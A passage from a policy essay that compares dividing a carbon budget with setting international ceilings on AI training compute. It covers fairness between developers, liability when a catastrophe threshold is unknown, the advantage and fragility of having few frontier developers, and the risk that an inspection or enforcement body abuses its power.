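Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often been right, and that their principle might have discouraged Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection to the principle. The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to whistleblowers or unpopular research. It is weaker for a system that might kill everyone, because history includes only gambles that humanity survived.

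### What countries can share out

Governments can divide a finite carbon budget. If a country had 4% of the world's people and produced 12% of its emissions, equal shares per person would give it about 5 of the remaining 130 Gt, while shares based on current emissions would give it about 16 Gt. A poor country could ask for more than an equal share per person because it still has homes and railways to build and rich countries have already used so much of the budget.

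Countries can't divide a ceiling on training compute the way they can divide a carbon budget. If ten countries split a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per model into ten limits of 10²³, they would only lower the ceiling. If they gave one country a higher limit than the rest, the danger would depend on that country's limit, and the stricter limits would add little protection.

The argument about past use also changes, because a company that trained a model below the ceiling five years ago hasn't used up anything a newcomer needs. Newcomers may still have a grievance, since established companies already have chips, customers and experienced staff, and the ceiling prevents anyone from overtaking them with a much more capable model. A treaty that banned new models above the ceiling but let developers keep old ones would add to that grievance.

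Countries can share access to the permitted systems, the income from them and seats on the body that sets the ceiling. Blomquist and colleagues want safety rules that neither hold back the use of AI against poverty nor reinforce existing inequalities between countries. Sharing may also make the ceiling more stable. In the first of the two-developer tables, a developer gains 5 by defecting, so an arrangement that gave it 6 as long as it complied would remove the incentive to defect.

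### Many small contributions or one crossing

Responsibility for warming can be roughly proportional to emissions, because a country that emitted a tenth of all carbon dioxide caused about a tenth of the warming from it.

When the threshold is unknown, the developer who crosses it may have taken much less risk than one who didn't. In the earlier example of a threshold somewhere in the next 100 points, suppose one developer raises the frontier from 0 to 59 without harm, and a second then raises it to 60 and causes a catastrophe. The second developer's step carried a risk of only 1 in 41, or about 2%, while the first developer took a 59% risk and was lucky.

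Judging developers by the risk they take seems fairer. For the worst outcomes, it is also the only method that could influence them, because no court would be left to award damages. It means holding the first developer to account even though nothing went wrong.

Liability can still work for disasters that people survive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the industry, but each developer still has an incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the losses. Making all developers liable for losses beyond what the company at fault can pay would give them a reason to watch one another. Blomquist and colleagues warn that shared responsibility mustn't weaken the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power to prevent harm.

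### Does it help that there are so few developers?

Almost 200 countries take part in climate negotiations, whereas only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build frontier AI. A small group can negotiate more easily, and its members' actions are easier to see. Climate diplomats have tried to get the same advantage by starting with small groups. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes a joint announcement by the United States and China that many people saw as an attempt to encourage other countries before global talks.

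A government with several leading developers might also restrain them for its own safety, whatever other countries did. That would keep some of the developers most likely to cross the threshold from doing so. It wouldn't protect the country from developers elsewhere, and Blomquist and colleagues note that governments acting separately can make a race worse.

Inspectors would have fewer sites to check than for emissions, but they would have to make fewer mistakes. Climate agreements have lasted despite the large gap between scientists' and governments' emissions figures, whereas one undetected training run might be enough to break an AI ceiling. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty.

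The number of developers could well grow in that way, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Governments also reverse their policies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites President Trump's cancellation of his predecessor's executive order on AI. One such reversal could end an agreement that has only two or three essential members. The small number of developers is therefore an advantage, but probably a temporary one, which is a reason to negotiate early.

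### The danger of a powerful enforcer

If a single violation could be fatal, governments may want extraordinary powers to prevent one, and those powers could themselves be dangerous. An agency that can inspect every data centre could spy on the work done there. A government that controls the supply of chips could cut off political opponents or foreign competitors. Blomquist and colleagues observe that great powers might set safety standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead.

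Enforcing a carbon budget carries less of this risk because a regulator doesn't gain a powerful new technology by stopping other people's emissions, whereas an AI enforcer might have one. Miotti's consortium would be exempt from the cap, so whoever controlled it could have a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. AI Impacts warns that leaders in that position might take the benefits for their own country or their political allies.

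This is a strong objection to exempting the enforcer from the ceiling, but a weaker one to a ceiling that applies to everyone, because nobody would then be allowed to have the most powerful systems. Having no ceiling wouldn't keep power dispersed either if the first company or government to build a superintelligence could dominate the others.

Inspection becomes harder to protect from abuse as dangerous training needs fewer chips. As long as such training takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites and leave ordinary computer users alone. If better algorithms made it possible with hardware that fits in an office or a home, enforcing the same ceiling would require surveillance of millions of people. Several governments could reduce the scope for abuse by running the inspections jointly, publishing the findings and giving the inspection agency's powers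 an expiry date. But a country that distrusts the other inspectors may still refuse to let them in.
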